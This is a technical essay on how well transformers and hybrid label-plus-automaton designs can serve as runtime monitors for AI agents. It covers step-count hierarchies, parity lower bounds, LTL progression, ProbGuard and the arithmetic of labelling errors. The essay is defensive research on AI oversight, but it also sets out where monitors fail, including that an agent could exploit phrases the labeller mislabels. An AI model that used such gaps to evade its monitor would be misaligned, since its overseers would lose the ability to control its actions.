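With polynomially many steps, transformers recognise exactly the languages in P, a class that is not a level of the Chomsky hierarchy. P includes every context-free language but, unless P equals PSPACE, not every context-sensitive one. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that no single polynomial number of steps is enough for all of P. For any reasonable budget $r(n) \geq n$ and any $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a language that some transformer can recognise in about $r(n)^{1+\varepsilon}$ steps but that no transformer can recognise in a number of steps proportional to $r(n)$.

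Their proof first shows that transformers can solve more problems with $r(n)^9$ steps than with $r(n)$. This follows from the classical theorem that more time gives Turing machines more power, because transformers and Turing machines can imitate each other with limited loss of speed. To narrow the gap, Le and colleagues add filler symbols to the input, which makes a given number of steps a smaller budget relative to the input's length. If $r(n)$ steps were as powerful as $r(n)^{1+\varepsilon}$, this padding would show that the same holds for the next higher budget, and so on up to $r(n)^9$, contradicting the first result. The method doesn't work for budgets smaller than the input length, which would best suit a fast monitor.

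### Unlimited steps and counter machines

Proofs that transformers with unlimited steps can compute anything a Turing machine can had long relied on hard attention. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, proved the same result for softmax attention. According to *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026), their construction keeps the model's size fixed and needs only log precision.

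Jiang and colleagues avoid the problem of locating a tape head by simulating counter machines, which are as powerful as Turing machines. Each token the transformer writes stands for one move of the machine, such as "subtract 2 from the first counter". The counter's current value is its starting value plus the effects of all the moves so far, and softmax attention can count those moves with C-RASP.

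Without written steps, C-RASP can't determine whether a trace contains an even number of presses. With them, the transformer can do this by repeatedly writing a token that stands for removing two presses. If the trace has $a$ presses and the transformer has written $m$ of these tokens, it writes another when $a - 2m > 0$ and accepts when $a - 2m = 0$. For four presses, it writes two tokens and accepts. For five, it writes three, which leaves $-1$, and it rejects because no instruction covers a negative result.

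Counting programs with written steps still cannot follow every rule. Jiang and colleagues show that, up to length $n$, a finite-state machine of polynomial size can imitate any such program. The nesting and plan rules need exponentially many states, so no such program can follow them. Adding *relative position encodings*, which let attention depend on how two positions are related, makes the programs fully general.

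Their theory also predicts that an idealised learner will generalise to longer inputs. They tested this by training models on inputs of up to 100 symbols in five arithmetic tasks, such as recognising prime numbers. With numbers written as tallies, accuracy was at least 99.7% on inputs of 201 to 300 symbols. With binary numbers, it was 100% with relative position encodings but 0% without them. The training data contained the correct intermediate steps, which a developer can generate only for a rule that already has a precise definition.

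With an unlimited token budget, a monitor used as a gate might keep writing and never reach a verdict. In practice, it needs a token limit and a default, such as blocking the action, for when it reaches that limit without a verdict.

### How many steps a rule needs

In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove that a transformer with unique hard attention needs no written steps to recognize a finite-state language in AC0. For any other finite-state language, the number of steps must grow at least in proportion to the input length. The revocation and mode rules are in AC0, but the toggle and custody rules are not.

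The proof shows that if the chain is short, one can fix some of the input symbols so that every head reads only fixed symbols or a few others. Fixing a few more symbols then determines every written token and the verdict, while most of the input is still free to vary. A monitor that computes parity can't have a fixed verdict here, because changing any free symbol changes the correct answer. It isn't enough to argue that every press matters and each head reads only one event, because every event also matters for "no event is a *send*", which one head can check by looking for a *send*.

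Amiri and colleagues also trained transformers on parity with up to 500 bits. The transformers succeeded at all lengths when they wrote the running parity after every bit, or after every second or third bit, but failed when they wrote it less often. Replacing the running parity with a repeated filler token helped much less, even when the filler was longer than the input. In theory, a hard-attention transformer that writes only filler needs more than polynomially many tokens to compute parity.

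The lower bound applies to the worst-case input and to this kind of attention. A transformer that averages over positions can in principle count presses without writing any reasoning steps, although training rarely produces one that does. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether such a transformer could learn to solve parity with a chain of thought much shorter than the input.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that a weaker model, with constant precision and vectors whose length grows as $\log n$, can evaluate any circuit of $T$ gates in $T$ steps. In the paper's experiments, writing out steps greatly improved accuracy on composing permutations, the computation behind the custody rule, especially in transformers with few layers.

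### The cost in delay

Every token the monitor writes delays the action it is checking. Suppose it writes 100 tokens per second and starts afresh at each decision. After 1,000 swaps, it has to write 1,000 holders, one token each, which takes 10 seconds. Checking every event of the session this way takes about 500,000 tokens. If the monitor instead keeps its notes between decisions, it writes one token per event, or 1,000 in all, and each decision takes a hundredth of a second. The notes then work like the state of a recurrent network, and the agent must not be able to edit them.

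Claude Code's auto mode limits the delay in another way, by having its classifier write out reasoning only for actions that the first stage has flagged. This reasoning can correct false alarms, but it can't catch violations that the first stage missed. A missed violation would be the more serious error for a rule like custody, where a single pass may be too shallow.

### A stack attached to a network

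A separate memory raises the ceiling without extra text. In a design that Armand Joulin and Tomas Mikolov published in 2015, a recurrent network controls a stack. At each event it computes a value to push and three weights that add up to one, for pushing, popping and leaving the stack alone. The new content of each cell below the top is a mixture,

$$s_t(i) = a_{\text{push}}\, s_{t-1}(i-1) + a_{\text{pop}}\, s_{t-1}(i+1) + a_{\text{keep}}\, s_{t-1}(i),$$

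and the network reads the top cell at the next step. Weights of exactly 0 and 1 make this an ordinary stack, which is enough for the nesting rule. The mixture allows training to adjust the weights gradually. Training can succeed, since the stack and tape networks that Delétang and colleagues tested learned tasks that simple recurrent networks could not.

The mixture also makes the memory inexact. Suppose the network gives every intended push a weight of 0.99 and gives the remaining 0.01 to leaving the stack unchanged. After 100 further pushes, only $0.99^{100}$, or 37%, of an item is at the correct depth, and the rest has spread over the cells above that depth. A developer can avoid this by rounding the weights to 0 or 1 after training, so that the network only chooses the operation and an ordinary program carries it out. For rules like the approval and nesting rules, the kind of event determines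 the operation, so the network only has to recognise events.

### Labels from a model, state from a program

In this split design, a learned model reads each message or tool call and assigns it a label such as *approve*, *release* or *other*. An automaton or counter then updates the state and returns the verdict. The table shows an example in which an agent pays invoices under the approval rule.

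| Event | Label | Unused approvals | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager writes "Fine, pay the printer" | approve | 1 | |
| The agent opens an invoice | other | 1 | allow |
| The manager writes "The courier too" | approve | 2 | |
| The agent proposes to pay the printer | release | 1 | allow |
| The agent proposes to pay the courier | release | 0 | allow |
| The agent proposes to pay the courier again | release | 0 | block |

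The model needs to understand that "The courier too" is an approval, which no counter could do. It doesn't need to remember how many approvals there have been, so the length of the session makes no difference unless a label depends on something said long before. (The counter enforces only the number of payments. Matching each payment to its own approval would take one counter per payee.)

*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* uses this design with a different kind of state. Alamdari and colleagues write rules in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to "and", "or" and "not". The formula $\Box\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ holds now and at every later step, and $\Diamond\varphi$ that it holds now or at some later step. The revocation rule is

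$$\Box(\textit{revoke} \rightarrow \Box\,\neg\textit{send}).$$

After each event, the monitor rewrites the formula into one that the rest of the trace must satisfy, a technique called *progression*. To progress $\Box\varphi$, it progresses $\varphi$ through the present event and also requires $\Box\varphi$ to hold from the next event on.

On the trace *send, revoke, send*, the first event leaves the formula unchanged because nothing has been revoked. After *revoke*, the formula becomes

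$$\Box\,\neg\textit{send} \;\wedge\; \Box(\textit{revoke} \rightarrow \Box\,\neg\textit{send}).$$

The next *send* makes the left half false, so the whole formula is false and the monitor reports a violation. If a formula becomes true, the monitor reports that the trace has permanently satisfied the rule. Otherwise, the monitor has not yet reached a verdict. An automaton could also do this, but Alamdari and colleagues prefer progression because the remaining formula is readable, shows which rule an event broke, and lets a developer add rules during a run without building a new automaton.

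Progression handles only rules written in temporal logic, which, as Altabaa and colleagues note, describes exactly the star-free languages. It therefore covers the revocation and mode rules but not the toggle, custody or approval rules. A labeller could report "the system is armed" as a fact about each event, but it would have to count the presses itself. It is simpler to combine the labels with a three-state machine for the toggle rule or a counter for the approval rule.

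### Tests of the split

Alamdari and colleagues tested their monitor on agents in three simulated settings: planning truck deliveries, cooking in a text game and doing simple science experiments. The agents had rules about the order of events, and the auditors had to find every violation in the agents' logs. The auditors' F1 scores were averaged over 40 runs. F1 is high only if an auditor finds most of the violations and raises few false alarms.

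The split monitor scored highest throughout. Even with a small model as the labeller, it beat large models that judged the logs directly, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Giving these large models examples and the correct labels for every step did not reliably improve their scores, which suggests they had more trouble tracking the order of events than recognising them.

A second set of tests used artificial traces in which every label was obvious. The models had to decide, without tools, whether one event eventually followed another. Smaller models began to fail when the events were about 10 steps apart, and their accuracy approached chance as the gap grew towards 1,000. Frontier models handled this rule well, but their accuracy fell with distance on a more complicated rule, and also when they had to check more rules at once, up to 20.

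The same monitor can look ahead by sampling possible continuations and estimating the chance of a violation within the next three steps. If the risk is too high, it picks the best of five alternative outputs, reminds the agent of the rule, or takes the next action from a model instructed only to obey the rules. For every combination of agent and setting, at least one of these methods reduced violations without a significant loss in task performance.

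Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, learn such predictions from past runs. A developer chooses a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen, and each combination of answers is an abstract state. The system counts how often each state follows each other one. It estimates the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$ as

$$\frac{n_{ij} + 1}{n_i + k_i},$$

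where $n_{ij}$ is the number of times the move occurred, $n_i$ is the number of moves out of $i$, and $k_i$ is the number of moves from $i$ that are possible at all. Adding 1 keeps a move that happened not to occur from getting a probability of zero. The result is a *Markov chain*, from which a standard program computes the probability of never reaching an unsafe state. The monitor intervenes if that probability falls below a threshold.

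For rules with deadlines, Wang and colleagues run the chain alongside an exact automaton. One traffic rule requires a car approaching a stop line at a yellow light to stop within 100 control cycles, or 10 seconds. The automaton starts a countdown when the yellow light appears, returns to its idle state if the car stops, and enters a violation state if time runs out.

In tests with a household agent based on GPT-4o-mini, the monitor either stopped the agent or warned it and let it reconsider.

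| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

In seven scenarios with a driving simulator, the monitor gave a warning before every violation. At a threshold of 0.3, the warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead, with no false alarms on safe drives. At 0.7, the longest warning was 38.66 seconds, but the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe drive. A monitor that intervenes based on a probability acts before a bad prefix exists, so it cannot be transparent in the sense that exactness requires.

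Each check adds little delay. With probabilities computed in advance, it takes 5 to 8 milliseconds for the smallest household models and less than 50 milliseconds for one with 32 states. In the driving tests, it takes about 100 milliseconds.

The predictions aren't guaranteed to be accurate. Wang and colleagues used 30 recorded runs per scenario, but they calculate that an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence requires at least 185 runs for driving and 530 for household tasks, and in some cases far more. The chain also assumes that the future depends only on the present abstract state. If the developer's chosen facts don't include whether a system is armed, histories with one press and two presses end in the same state, and the chain can't distinguish them however many runs are recorded.

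### When a label is wrong

Alamdari and colleagues prove that their monitor never reports a violation or a success wrongly, provided that the labeller makes no mistakes. A counter or automaton is exact under the same condition. The split therefore turns a question about memory into one about labels, and label errors accumulate. If each label is wrong with probability 0.1%, independently of the others, the probability of at least one wrong label in 200 events is

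$$1 - 0.999^{200} \approx 18\%.$$

To bring this down to 1%, the labeller could make only about one mistake in 20,000 events.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because a labeller that mislabels a phrase once will probably mislabel it again. For 200 events the figure can't exceed 20%, however the errors are related, as long as the average rate is right. But the average rate is irrelevant if an agent or an outsider knows which phrases the labeller gets wrong and uses them on purpose.

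The harm from a wrong label depends on the rule. Under the mode rule, the next correctly labelled command overwrites the mistake. Under the toggle rule, a missed press leaves the system recorded as disarmed when it is armed. Every later press flips both the recorded state and the actual state, so the two stay opposite unless there is another error. The table gives the chance that the monitor's state is wrong at the end of a trace, assuming that one event in 20 is a mode command and that every labelling error affects the state.

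| Events | At least one wrong label | Mode wrong at the end | Toggle wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 18% | 2% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 2% | 43% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 2% | 50% |

After 10,000 events, the toggle monitor is no more accurate than a coin toss, although its automaton has made no mistake. The custody rule has the same problem. If the monitor records the wrong holder, later swaps won't correct the error, because each swap moves the wrong holder and the right one to two different accounts.

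A rule can be easy to compute and still be sensitive to labelling errors. If the labeller misses a revocation, the monitor allows messages until the user revokes consent again. If the labeller marks a revocation that never happened, the monitor blocks every message for the rest of the session. Under the approval rule, each false approval permits at most one extra release, while each missed approval can only block legal releases. A developer who mainly wants to prevent unauthorised releases should therefore have the labeller treat unclear messages as *other*.

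The same arithmetic applies to a transformer that writes the holder after each swap, since every later holder depends on the earlier ones. Alamdari and colleagues have a version of their monitor that resets after each reported violation, so that one wrong label doesn't permanently determine the verdict. A reset doesn't give the monitor the true state, but the monitor can often get it from another system. The alarm panel can report whether it is armed, and the access system can report who holds the credential. If the monitor reads the panel every 200 events, the chance that the monitor has the wrong toggle state never exceeds 16%, however long the agent runs.
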